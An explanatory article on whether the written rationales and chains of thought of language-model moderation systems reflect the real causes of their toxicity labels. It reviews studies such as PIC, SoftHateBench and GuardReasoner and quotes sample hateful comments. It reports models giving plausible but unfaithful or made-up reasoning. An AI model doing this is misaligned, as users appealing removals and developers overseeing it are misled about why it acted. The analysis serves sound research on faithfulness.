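# Step-by-step explanations in toxic-content moderation: do they reflect the reasoning behind the label?

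## What does a moderation model give when it explains a label?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages an online service will carry and which it will remove or restrict. Large services receive far more posts than people can read, so software makes many of these decisions by giving each post a label, such as "toxic" or "non-toxic". Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now assign these labels and write a reason for each one, called a rationale. A rationale can be sensible even if the reasons it gives did not lead the model to the label.

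### Toxicity, hate speech and policy

Much research on online abuse follows Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, in defining a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech is narrower because it targets people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation, so calling a stranger an idiot is toxic but isn't hate speech. Researchers often blur the two, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) show in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers.

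What a service takes down depends on its policy, the written rules on what it does not allow, rather than on either term. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules as a stack, with broad principles for the whole platform at the top, rules for single products below them, and detailed instructions for the people who label examples at the bottom. Laws also shape the policy (a German law of 2017 obliged platforms to remove clearly illegal content), but the service writes most of it. For example, a video-game forum may ban talk of cheating, which no definition of toxicity covers. A label is therefore right or wrong only under a particular policy, and in practice the people who apply that policy to examples judge which it is.

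### From scores to policies in the prompt

For most of the past decade the standard tool was Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sent it a short text, received a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and flagged the text if the score was above a threshold the website had chosen, say 0.7. At its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. It scored each text without information about the speaker or the conversation, and it gave no reasons. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. In *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit of how moderation systems treat reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang (2026) see the closure as a sign of a wider move to language models.

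Perspective was a trained classifier. To build one, policy staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label thousands of examples, and training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) stresses that the classifier never receives the policy itself. It learns whatever patterns separate the unsafe examples from the safe ones, and it has to be retrained when a rule changes.

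Developers can put a moderation policy directly into a language model's prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts to write. They can then change a rule by editing the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models from October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, and then gives a label. The documentation of Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, has a short example for the smaller model. The policy forbids requests for credentials or secret keys, and the message to check is a request for a production key. Under the policy, the model should return a 1 for a violation, along with the category "secrets". OpenAI also publishes ready-made policy prompts on subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges, for developers who don't want to write their own.

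This reasoning takes time and computing power. In some domains, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and passes on only the content they flag.

Meta, the largest social media company, announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). By June, language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests for the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times*.

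### Four explanations of one comment

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of harmless comments that models label toxic, includes the comment "Stop confusing liberals with facts." It contains no slur or swear word. One reader will see a tired political joke and another an insult to the intelligence of everyone on the left, and a moderator could defend labeling it toxic or non-toxic under many policies. Suppose a model labels it toxic. The outputs in the table below and the policy clause are all invented.

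| Form of rationale | Invented output | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | Stop confusing **liberals** with facts. | Usually added after the label |
| Sentence after the label | Toxic. The comment belittles people for their political views. | After the label |
| Chain of thought | The speaker wants someone to stop giving liberals facts. This implies that liberals cannot handle facts, which insults a group. Toxic. | Before the label |
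| Quoted policy clause | Toxic, under rule 3: "Do not demean people for their political beliefs." | Before or after the label |

Highlights can come from two sources. Separate analysis methods, such as LIME, estimate which words influenced a prediction, though Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that these methods require so much computation that they are hard to apply to the largest models. A developer can also ask the language model to list the important words, but this list is generated text, like any other rationale, and is not based on a measurement of each word's influence.

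Wang and colleagues give real examples of explanations written after the label. They instructed a GPT model to explain why a given comment was toxic and showed it a sample answer they had written, in which a remark about liberals was toxic because it was very likely the work of "a conservative engaging in online bullying". The model then explained the toxic label on two other harmless comments, "Can you read?" and "I hope you have no children in school." It gave almost the same explanation for both, that the speaker wanted to belittle another person's intelligence. Wang and colleagues judged such answers too generic to be useful and turned to indirect methods. Their instruction already stated that the comment was toxic, so the model only had to find support for that label.

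Many systems give less explanation than any row of the table. Chance and Chang's audit included guard models, which screen the prompts and responses of another AI system. Of these, ShieldGemma returns the probability that a text breaks the policy, Llama Guard 3 returns a safe-or-unsafe flag with a hazard category, and WildGuard returns a set of yes-or-no answers. Even a model built to reason may give no explanation. When Wang and colleagues turned on GPT-5's reasoning mode, gave it the comment about liberals, and told it to answer only yes or no, the response contained no reasoning text.

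A rationale can influence the label only if it comes first, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and computes each token from all the text so far, including the policy, the post and its own output. A chain of thought comes before the label and so can influence it. A sentence written after the label is a post-hoc rationale, which may still describe the cause of the label correctly.

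Reasoning written before the label can influence it, but may not. The label "toxic" might be fixed from the first token, with the model generating reasoning that leads to it. A rationale written after the label comes too late to influence it, but the request for one could still have an effect because it is already in the prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to experiments in which merely asking for explanations changed how accurate the predictions were.

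### Plausible and faithful

A rationale is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it states what actually led the model to its label. If the word "liberals" alone led a model to label a comment toxic, the rationale "this comment belittles people's intelligence" would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful rationale would be "this comment contains the word 'liberals'", which readers would not find convincing.

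Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must measure whether an explanation is plausible to people separately from whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations what people's reasons sound like, then comments on another component's decisions. They also reject testing faithfulness by asking people whether rationales seem right, because anyone who could tell that a rationale was faithful would already have to understand the model and would not need the rationale. Experienced moderators who approve of a model's reasons are therefore measuring plausibility, and researchers have to experiment on the model to learn about faithfulness.

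Plausibility is hard to judge in this field because annotators of hate speech often disagree about a post, and even those who choose the same label may have different reasons for it. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore object to scoring a model's rationale against a single human one. A careful reader could accept either "it insults a group" or "it is meant to shut down debate" as an explanation for the label on the comment about liberals.

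An explanation's faithfulness is separate from the label's correctness, since a model can accurately explain how it reached a wrong label or defend a correct one with reasons that played no part in the decision. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any rationale to capture a model's whole computation, and ask instead whether it is faithful enough for its use. Some evidence suggests that models' explanations contain information about their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a second model predicted a model's behaviour better after reading that model's explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

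### Counting errors

Researchers usually report how well a moderation model labels posts as an F1 score. Imagine 100 comments, of which human annotators consider 20 toxic. A model flags 25 comments, and 15 of those are among the 20. The other 10 flagged comments are false positives, harmless posts with a toxic label. The 5 toxic comments that the model let through are false negatives. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are truly toxic, is 15/25, or 0.60. Recall, the share of toxic comments that the model flagged, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 combines them:

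F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model had an F1 score (where 100% is perfect) of 82.9% on a moderation test set from 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries to a chatbot. On a harder internal test, where an answer counted only if the model applied several policies correctly at once, its accuracy was 46.3%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. None of these figures measures the chain of thought, so a model could score 100% even if the reasons it gave had nothing to do with its labels.

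A single score can also fail to show where the errors fall. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 30,000 harmless comments from news sites. It wrongly flagged 674 (49%) of the 1,381 that contained offensive words and 1,589 (under 6%) of the 28,619 that did not. Despite its much lower error rate, the second group had more than twice as many wrongly flagged comments, and offensive words cannot explain those errors.

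Platform averages raise the same problem. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports complaints from Meta employees that the company's AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay. Meta replied that in its tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Both accounts could be true, since the systems could make fewer mistakes on average but many more in particular languages.

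### Appeals, policy edits and bias

A user who appeals a removal has to argue against the reason given. If the notice reads "belittles people for their political views", the user who posted the comment about liberals will protest that it was a joke about an argument. But if the word "liberals" triggered the label, that protest doesn't address the cause, and the next comment containing the word will be removed too. Jacovi and Goldberg make the point with the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

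The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists better explanations for users as a hoped-for benefit of language models and trouble with sarcasm as a known risk. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has asked for public comments on how appeals and audits should work. Press reports don't make clear who reviews appeals at Meta. According to the June account, human reviewers handled most of them, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, wrote in July that the only recourse was often more AI. If a second model reviews the appeal with the first model's rationale in its prompt, that rationale comes before the new label and can influence it.

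Policy writers also depend on rationales. OpenAI says developers can review the chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions, and then revise the policy accordingly. In its technical report of the same day, however, OpenAI warns that these chains can contain made-up content, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. A developer who rewrites rule 3 because the chain of thought cited it may therefore be fixing the wrong thing. The problem could be the prompt's layout, since Palla and colleagues note that swapping paragraphs for bullet points can noticeably change a model's output. A revision can also seem more successful than it is. When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory usage to the prompt, the models' justifications changed more than their decisions did.

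The lack of reasons for labels first caused trouble when models were biased. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Outside researchers could measure such disparities but could not trace their source, because they had little access to the data and labelling behind the scores. Written rationales seem to offer a way to find the source, provided that a biased model's rationale mentions the feature that affected the label. Wang and colleagues tested for bias without relying on rationales, by placing a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments and varying its wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 2.14% of the comments when the introduction was "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented", 1.36% when "a Democrat" replaced "a Republican", and 0.98% when a neutral introduction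 mentioned neither politics nor a party. The gap between the parties was much smaller for GPT-4, at 0.76% against 0.60%. A moderator who saw only one version of each comment, with a fluent reason attached, would have had no sign that the speaker's party affected the results.

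## Can reasoning steps written by experts guide a model to implied abuse?

A reader who takes "Stop confusing liberals with facts" as an insult has added the unstated premise that facts confuse liberals. Researchers use the term "implicit toxicity" for abuse that a writer implies without openly offensive words. A model can't find it by looking for slurs, so several research groups have written out the steps a trained reader takes and given them to models as instructions or examples.

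### The missing premise

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, compare "shoot those immigrants" with "let's donate a boat for them to go home". Both are hostile to immigrants, but a model may reject the first because it contains the word "shoot" and accept the second. To recognize the hostility in the second, a reader has to infer that the offer of a boat is insincere.

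Theories of argument offer a way to list what the reader adds. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) uses one of them, the Argumentum Model of Topics, to analyse posts that use reasonable-sounding language to argue for excluding a group. The table follows that paper's example.

| Part of the argument | Example | Stated in the post? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | Groups that increase crime harm the community. | Yes |
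| Claim about the group | This group increases crime in our town. | Yes |
| Premise | This group harms our community. | No |
| Maxim | If something causes harm, it should be controlled. | No |
| Conclusion | This group should be expelled. | No |

Either of the stated sentences could appear in a newspaper column about policing. A reader could accept both and still reject the conclusion, because the maxim has exceptions. A moderator who removes the post is inferring what the writer wants readers to conclude, and a useful rationale would have to state that inference.

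*A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) presents the toxic reasoning schema, a form for recording such inferences. One part is for the negative or positive situation, quality or behaviour that the message implies about someone. The other is for attitudes to that content, including those of the writer and of experts on the subject. A threat, for instance, is a negative future situation that the writer intends for the target. "White people invented civilization" attributes something positive to a group, but it counts as toxic under the schema because experts would not believe it.

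The same researchers applied the schema to Reddit threads in *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026). One commenter asked why Ukrainians in Poland thought it was okay to protest in a country that wasn't theirs. The annotators recorded the implication that Ukrainian refugees behave badly compared with Polish citizens, and that the commenter believes this. The researchers compared GPT-4o's forms with the annotators' for 47 English comments that the annotators agreed had a toxic implication. GPT-4o matched at least one annotator in 23 cases, 13 of them with small differences. It found no implication in 14 cases. In the remaining 10, its form matched no annotator's, although its free-text description was often closer than the form. The annotators also differed from one another, but they usually accepted the other readings as valid. Finding an implication is therefore a separate task from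 judging it, and GPT-4o often failed to find it.

### A prompt based on relevance theory

Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed in the 1980s and 1990s, explains how people find implied meanings. An utterance is more relevant to a hearer the more it changes what they know or believe, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Hearers assume that someone who deliberately draws their attention has something relevant to convey. They try the interpretation that comes to mind most easily, add the background knowledge it needs, and stop when the utterance seems worth the effort. Someone who often hears liberals called naive will see the insult in the comment about facts almost at once, while someone from another country may never see it.

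Chen and Wang (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference Chain (PIC) Improving LLMs’ Reasoning of Authentic Implicit Toxic Language*, turned this theory into a prompt. They collected comments from two Chinese platforms, Weibo and RedNote, where censors watch feminist discussion closely and users have an incentive to be indirect. They searched with 55 keywords that users had given for their interests, such as "men with muscles", and removed openly abusive comments by hand. This left 4,000 post-comment pairs.

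Two annotators, both linguistics postgraduates specialising in implied meaning, sorted the pairs into non-toxic, toxic to women, toxic to men, and "anti-toxic". Chen and Wang kept only the 3,097 pairs the annotators agreed on: 2,148 non-toxic, 682 toxic to women, 193 toxic to men and 74 anti-toxic. The test therefore leaves out almost a quarter of the pairs, presumably the most debatable ones.

For 400 of the toxic comments, the annotators also wrote expert traces, which explain step by step how the comment leads to its implied meaning. Another specialist checked the traces. Each had six steps adapted from Sperber and Wilson. Chen and Wang added the steps to a prompt one at a time and tested three models on the same 400 comments. With only the first two steps, the models were less accurate than with none. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the prompt included the step on linguistic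 cues in the comment, and it was high with all six steps.

Chen and Wang attribute the early drop to a difference between human inference and machine reasoning, but there may be a simpler explanation. Analyses in relevance theory typically begin by stating that someone has said something and that it is presumably worth attention. Neither statement gives new information to a model that has just received a comment to classify.

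They removed the opening two steps and rewrote the rest as general instructions, so that no expert has to analyse each new comment. The resulting prompt, the Pragmatic Inference Chain or PIC, has five steps:

1. Explain metaphors and words with special meanings in plain language. (The prompt gives two slang terms as examples, "sissy" and "delicate wife".)
2. Explain the literal meaning of the comment in plain language.
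3. Identify anything in that meaning that contradicts the principle of gender equality, or answer "None".
4. Decide whether the comment contains gender discrimination.
5. Choose a category.

One of the comments punned on 腩, a cut of beef, which sounds like 男, "man", and described its subject as born solely to entertain the writer. With the PIC steps, GPT-4o explained the pun, connected the beef to the mention of cooking in the context, restated the comment as a claim that men exist merely to amuse others, and labelled it toxic. When Chen and Wang used an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt or a single worked example instead, GPT-4o wrote vaguer reasoning about sarcasm and missed the toxicity.

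Chen and Wang compared PIC with several other prompts on all 3,097 pairs. The zero-shot prompt asked for a category without examples or steps. The chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step" and seven worked examples from a set of commonsense questions. The rules prompt added general safety principles from Llama 2, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each cell below gives accuracy, then F1, in percent.

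| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-v2.5 | DeepSeek-v3 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.95 / 67.73 | 55.03 / 61.35 | 44.97 / 45.55 | 55.23 / 61.43 | 55.29 / 57.13 |
| Chain of thought | 58.46 / 63.21 | 47.00 / 53.88 | 51.61 / 55.71 | 61.78 / 65.82 | 54.29 / 61.73 |
| Rules | 72.18 / 73.45 | 61.72 / 66.65 | 52.10 / 53.81 | 63.67 / 70.24 | 58.84 / 59.95 |
| PIC steps | 76.21 / 76.68 | 68.82 / 68.87 | 64.88 / 66.30 | 74.37 / 75.59 | 55.87 / 61.02 |
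| PIC steps and rules | 77.24 / 77.53 | 69.24 / 70.96 | 66.95 / 68.80 | 78.76 / 79.11 | 56.39 / 60.24 |

The PIC steps raised accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points over the zero-shot prompt for the four general-purpose models. Ordinary chain of thought helped the two DeepSeek models but hurt GPT-4o and Llama. Only QwQ-32B, a model trained specifically to reason, gained almost nothing from PIC.

The experts' traces helped the models much less than the instructions derived from them. When Chen and Wang added three expert traces to the PIC prompt as worked examples, accuracy rose by 6 points for DeepSeek-v2.5, fell slightly for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, and fell by 15 points for Llama. They compare this to findings in psychology that people make such inferences using general rules rather than particular cases.

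### Where the gains come from

Chen and Wang describe the models without PIC as struggling to beat chance. A stricter baseline is to answer "non-toxic" every time, which would be right on 2,148 of the 3,097 pairs, or 69.4%. No model reaches that figure with the zero-shot or chain-of-thought prompt. With the PIC steps, GPT-4o exceeds it by about seven percentage points and DeepSeek-v3 by about five, but Llama and DeepSeek-v2.5 still fall short.

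The program would never catch any abuse, of course, and F1 penalises it for that. With several categories, one common method is to calculate F1 for each and average the results, weighted by the size of the category. Chen and Wang's F1 scores are close enough to their accuracies to suggest that they used this method. For the non-toxic category, the program has a precision of 0.694 and a recall of 1. For the other categories its F1 is zero, so its overall score is:

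F1 = 0.694 × (2 × 0.694 × 1) / (0.694 + 1) ≈ 0.57

By this measure, all five models beat the program when they use the PIC steps. The improvement over zero-shot also remains, though it is smaller in three of the four general-purpose models: 9 points instead of 12 for GPT-4o, 8 instead of 14 for Llama, and 14 instead of 19 for DeepSeek-v3.

These scores do not show whether PIC helped the models find implied abuse or leave harmless comments alone. GPT-4o gave about 1,100 wrong answers with the zero-shot prompt, but only 949 pairs are in a category other than non-toxic. Even if it got all of those wrong, it must also have mislabelled more than 150 harmless comments. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek-v2.5 mislabelled at least 750. False accusations were a large share of at least one model's errors, and step 3 of PIC is a likely remedy because it allows the model to answer "None". Separate results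 for each category would show how much of the gain came from fewer false accusations.

The same problem affects the trial that shaped the prompt. All 400 comments in it were toxic, so any step that made a model label more comments toxic would have raised its accuracy. Perhaps the two discarded steps made the models label fewer comments toxic, which would have lowered accuracy in the trial but could have been an improvement on the full set, with its 2,148 harmless comments.

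The experts' later steps may also have revealed the label. An annotator who already knows that a comment is toxic will end the explanation with its toxic meaning, so a model given that explanation doesn't have to infer the meaning itself. High accuracy with all six steps would then be expected, and would be little evidence that the model could make the inference on its own. The final PIC prompt avoids this problem because the model has to write its own explanation.

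However, PIC specifies what the model should look for. Step 3 includes the principle of gender equality, and step 4 is a question about gender discrimination, close to the one the annotators had answered. Part of the gain may come from this criterion rather than from the steps leading up to it. This is plausible because the rules prompt improved all five models, although its safety principles contain no chain of inference and were not written for this dataset. In GPT-4o, its accuracy gain was two-thirds of PIC's. PIC's F1 score was 2 to 5 points higher than the rules prompt's in GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek-v3, and 12 points higher in DeepSeek-v2.5.

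A fair test would need one prompt that states the gender-equality criterion without the steps, and another that gives the steps without the criterion. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) uses comparable controls to study implied meaning in general. Some of its prompts tell a model to think in line with an irrelevant theory, such as graph theory, or an invented one called "Majoritarian Consensus Pragmatics". If a made-up theory helped as much as a real one, the content of the real theory could not be the reason for the gain. Chen and Wang had no such control, and their chain-of-thought prompt cannot serve as one because its worked examples are commonsense questions unrelated to abuse.

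QwQ-32B's results have more than one possible explanation. Chen and Wang suggest that its training in logical reasoning may have weakened its ability to infer implied meaning. Another possibility is that instructions to reason in steps may add little, because QwQ writes a long chain of thought before it answers whatever the prompt. Results from one model aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. All five models also date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may need less help with slang.

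Even when PIC led to the right label, the written steps may not have caused it. Chen and Wang report that some of the models' chains reached the correct conclusion while leaving relevant cues or literal meanings unexplained, so the label in those cases did not depend on a complete chain. They praise the reasoning under PIC as "more explicit and coherent", but this describes how plausible it is, and they did not test whether altering a step changed the label.

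With PIC, all five models failed on about 7.5% of the pairs. Many of these involved a change of perspective, such as a man writing as if he were a woman to mock women. None of PIC's five steps has the model identify whose point of view the comment expresses, and Chen and Wang suggest adding one that does.

### Supplying the premise

While PIC leaves the model to find the missing premise, Su and colleagues tried supplying it. Their benchmark, SoftHateBench, rewrites each of 4,745 hateful comments from existing datasets in three ways that argue for the same hostile conclusion without slurs or threats. The plainest version names the group, another refers to it indirectly, and the most disguised is a casual post with disclaimers. One such post opens "I'm not against anyone's personal beliefs" and goes on to hint that secular societies have good reason to resist a certain religion. Across 12 classifiers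 and language models, the average detection rate fell from 76.8% for the original comments to 43.5% for the plainest rewrites and 21.2% for the most disguised.

Su and colleagues then gave three small language models the shared belief and the claim about the group, and added first the premise and then the maxim. All three improved, with the largest gains on the most disguised posts. On those, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 23.0% to 92.4% with the premise, and to 94.2% when the maxim was added. Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise hostility but can't reconstruct the inference that leads to it.

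This experiment has the same weakness as Chen and Wang's trial with 400 toxic comments. Every post was hateful, and the score counts only how many the model flagged, so a program that always answered "hateful" would get 100%. The premise is also much more openly hostile than the post. A model can flag a statement like "This group harms our community" without seeing any post. Qwen3-4B had flagged 93.5% of the original hateful comments, and it flagged almost exactly the same share of the disguised ones when given the premise, so it may have been responding only to the premise.

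A check with human readers supports this. Three annotators examined 500 of the most disguised posts, and a majority could infer a hostile position from the text in only 64.0% of them. If that sample is typical, Qwen3-4B, when given the premise and maxim, flagged many posts that most readers would not have found hostile. A moderation system that worked like this would remove posts for views that someone else attributed to the writer.

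To rule this out, researchers could attach hostile premises to harmless posts and count how many the model flags. Su and colleagues built a matched set of non-hateful posts, and GPT-5 mini, the best of the three models they tested, had an accuracy of 72.6% on a mixture of hateful and non-hateful posts. But they did not repeat the premise experiment on that mixture. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that even a small model can recognise an inference as hostile once someone has stated it. The hard part is producing the right inference from the post alone, and a general ability to reason doesn't guarantee it. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, flagged 10.7% of the most disguised posts, while the much smaller Gemma3-4B flagged 42.0%.

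### Generated traces in place of expert ones

Chen and Wang needed two trained annotators and a third specialist to produce 400 traces on one subject in one language. They suggest that models could now generate PIC-style traces as training material, but warn that these may be less apt than human ones. Later work has done this, at first for moral judgments.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, used exchanges between a person and a chatbot, with human judgments on whether the chatbot's reply was morally acceptable. They asked a DeepSeek model a series of questions about each reply: what actions it mentions, what consequences those actions would have, which basic values (such as care or fairness) are at stake, and what attitude the reply expresses toward the consequences. The last question gave the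 model the correct judgment and asked the model to explain it. The resulting reasoning traces are therefore post-hoc rationales, although they were used to train smaller models that had to produce the judgment themselves.

The method worked better than training on ordinary chains of thought. In the best case, a small Llama model reached 76.6% accuracy, against 66.5% with ordinary chains. Liu and colleagues did not test how much each step contributed, so the doubt about PIC remains. One well-chosen question, about values or consequences, might account for most of the gain.

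Chen, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to rewriting offensive replies and varied the number of steps. A "light" chain looks only for openly offensive words, while a "heavy" one works through actions, consequences and values. For openly toxic text, the light chain was enough, and its rewrites had lower toxicity scores than the heavy chain's. The heavy chain should be needed for indirect bias, but the paper's text and its results table contradict each other about which chain did better there. The work also leaves out implicitly toxic language, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is harder.

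They did run an experiment that Chen and Wang's work lacks. After the model had identified the offensive words or actions in a reply, they replaced these findings with random ones and let it write the correction. The similarity in meaning between the corrected replies and the offensive material rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for the light chain and from 0.66 to 0.72 for the heavy one, so the written diagnosis influenced the correction somewhat. A diagnosis may not influence a label in the same way, since a label is a single choice that the model may be able to make from the post alone.

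Moderators have to apply a written policy, which is narrower than morality in general. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) note in *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment in Language Models with Policy Reasoning Traces* that experts check a case against a policy step by step, but that records of their reasoning are expensive to obtain. As a substitute, they have a language model generate Policy Reasoning Traces, which link the facts of a case to the relevant clauses and a verdict. Developers can give a model these traces when it assesses a new case, or train the model on them.

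Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi tested the traces on HIPAA, the US law that protects medical information, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They report the best results so far on both, with improvements in commercial and freely available models. The models also became better at citing the right clause. The researchers add that the models used the traces heavily in their chains of thought, which suggests, but does not establish, that the traces affected the verdicts.

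Some of this should also apply to content moderation. A platform's policy has clauses and exceptions like a law but changes far more often, so it would help to be able to generate new traces easily after each revision. But the facts of a privacy case are usually stated. If a hospital has sent a patient's records to an advertiser, the question is which clause applies. With a comment like "Stop confusing liberals with facts", the dispute is over what it means. A trace can correctly cite the rule against demeaning people for their political beliefs and still be based on a misreading of a joke.

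Generated traces are weakest at interpreting implied abuse. A model that doesn't recognise 腩 as a pun on "man" will write a trace that misses the insult, however well it applies the rules. If it is given the correct label, it may invent a different justification for it. Experts who know the slang could be most useful here, by explaining what the comment means and leaving the model to apply the rules.

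*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that can reason before it gives a verdict, with traces that separate interpreting the input from applying the policies. Each trace begins with a single block that interprets the input. The model then takes each policy in turn, explains what it covers, compares the input with it, and gives a verdict of compliance or violation. It is instructed not to let its reasoning on one policy affect another. A reviewer can therefore see whether an error began with misreading the post or misreading a rule. If the first block is wrong, however, every verdict that follows may rest on the same misreading.

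## How are models trained to write reasons before a label?

A prompt like PIC has to accompany every comment, and a model may follow it badly. Developers can instead train a model to write reasons by default. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make some outputs more likely. Developers can favour outputs with the correct label, well-written reasons, or reasons that affected the label. Correct labels are easy to reward because a program can check them against an answer key. It is much harder to reward reasons for affecting the label because the text doesn't show whether they did.

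### Filling the gap in human annotations

Early work trained models on short notes by human annotators. Two datasets of online posts, SBIC and Implicit Hate, record which group a hateful post targets and what statement it implies. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) observed in *HARE* that these notes did little to improve detection, and suspected that reasoning steps were missing between the post and the note. For example, the post "How dark is my humour? It picks cotton" has the note "black folks are slaves". To link the two, a reader has to connect "dark" with skin colour and know that enslaved Black Americans picked cotton. Human annotators can skip these steps, but the steps are then missing from the examples used to train a small model.

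Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write out the missing steps in two ways. In Fr-HARE (for "free"), they asked it whether a post was offensive and why, and ended the prompt with "Let's explain step by step." In Co-HARE (for "conditioned"), they also gave it the annotators' notes and asked how the post led to the implied statement. Co-HARE's explanations are closer to the human notes, but its prompt reveals the label because only the hateful posts have such notes.

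GPT-3.5 then labelled each post again, with its own explanation included in the input. If this label matched the annotators', the explanation was used to train a smaller model. Otherwise, the smaller model was trained only on the correct label for that post.

Training on explanations improved the small model Flan-T5-large on SBIC. Its F1 was 82.8% after training on labels alone, 83.7% with the human notes, and 86.2% with Fr-HARE. GPT-3.5, its teacher model, scored lower, at 81.8% without step-by-step reasoning and 79.1% with it.

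However, the small model writes the label before the explanation. Its explanation of a new post is therefore a post-hoc rationale, and the higher F1 must come from training, where learning to write explanations also changed the parameters that produce the label. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the explanations of 50 hateful posts, and it rated HARE's above those of a model trained on the human notes. Those grades measure how plausible the explanations are.

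### Imitating a stronger model

GuardReasoner, a guard model, writes its reasons before its labels. It judges whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether a chatbot's response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused the request. To create its training data, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with public datasets in which people had supplied labels but no reasons. They gave GPT-4o the prompt, the response and the correct labels, and asked it to write the reasoning steps leading to those labels. This produced about 460,000 steps for 127,000 samples, an average of 3.6 per sample.

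The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs token by token. Here each output is a trace by GPT-4o followed by the correct labels. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which has two parts:

loss = −log P(trace | sample) − log P(labels | sample, trace)

The first part is small if the model is likely to write the same reasoning as GPT-4o. The second is small if it gives the correct labels after that reasoning. The largest GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens per query, while a version that gives only labels writes 17, so over nine-tenths of what the model learns to imitate is reasoning. The labels are easier to predict because GPT-4o had them when it wrote the trace, so the trace will usually reveal them.

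The second stage, preference training, uses pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Liu and colleagues had the model answer each sample several times, with some randomness, and kept the samples it got right sometimes but not always. For each of these hard samples, they picked one correct output at random as the preferred one and one incorrect output as the rejected one. They weighted the samples between 0.8 and 1.2, giving more weight to those with more wrong answers.

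Only the labels decided which output was preferred. Suppose a user asks how to kill a process on a Linux computer. One output describes the request as violent but politely worded, and labels it harmless. Another correctly explains that "kill" is a command for stopping a program, but adds that the computer may belong to someone else, and labels the request harmful. Training favours the whole first output, including its misreading of "kill", because its label is correct.

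The largest GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 84.1% on the three tasks, compared with 78.6% for GPT-4o with a chain of thought. It also did better than a version trained on the same samples without reasoning. The preference stage added less than one point.

Liu and colleagues tested the explanations by asking three annotators, who could see the model's label and reasoning, to relabel samples it had got wrong. They call this test "a crude proxy for explainability". After the corrections, the model's average F1 rose to 91.0%. The public datasets contain mistakes, and the explanations may help people find them. But the annotators re-examined only the model's errors, so its score was bound to rise, and convincing reasoning could have persuaded them even where the original label was right.

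### What a correct label can hide

HARE's filter and GuardReasoner's preference pairs both select reasoning by whether it ends in the correct label. In mathematics, this removes many bad arguments, because a bad argument rarely leads to the right number. It removes fewer in moderation, where labels usually have only two values and a guess is often right.

Suppose a teacher model reasons soundly about 60 of 100 posts and labels all 60 correctly. For the other 40, it guesses a label and writes a justification, and 20 of the guesses are right. The filter keeps the 80 traces with correct labels, and a quarter of those justify a guess. If the teacher receives the correct labels in advance, as GPT-4o did, all 100 traces can end in the correct label, so the filter may remove none of them.

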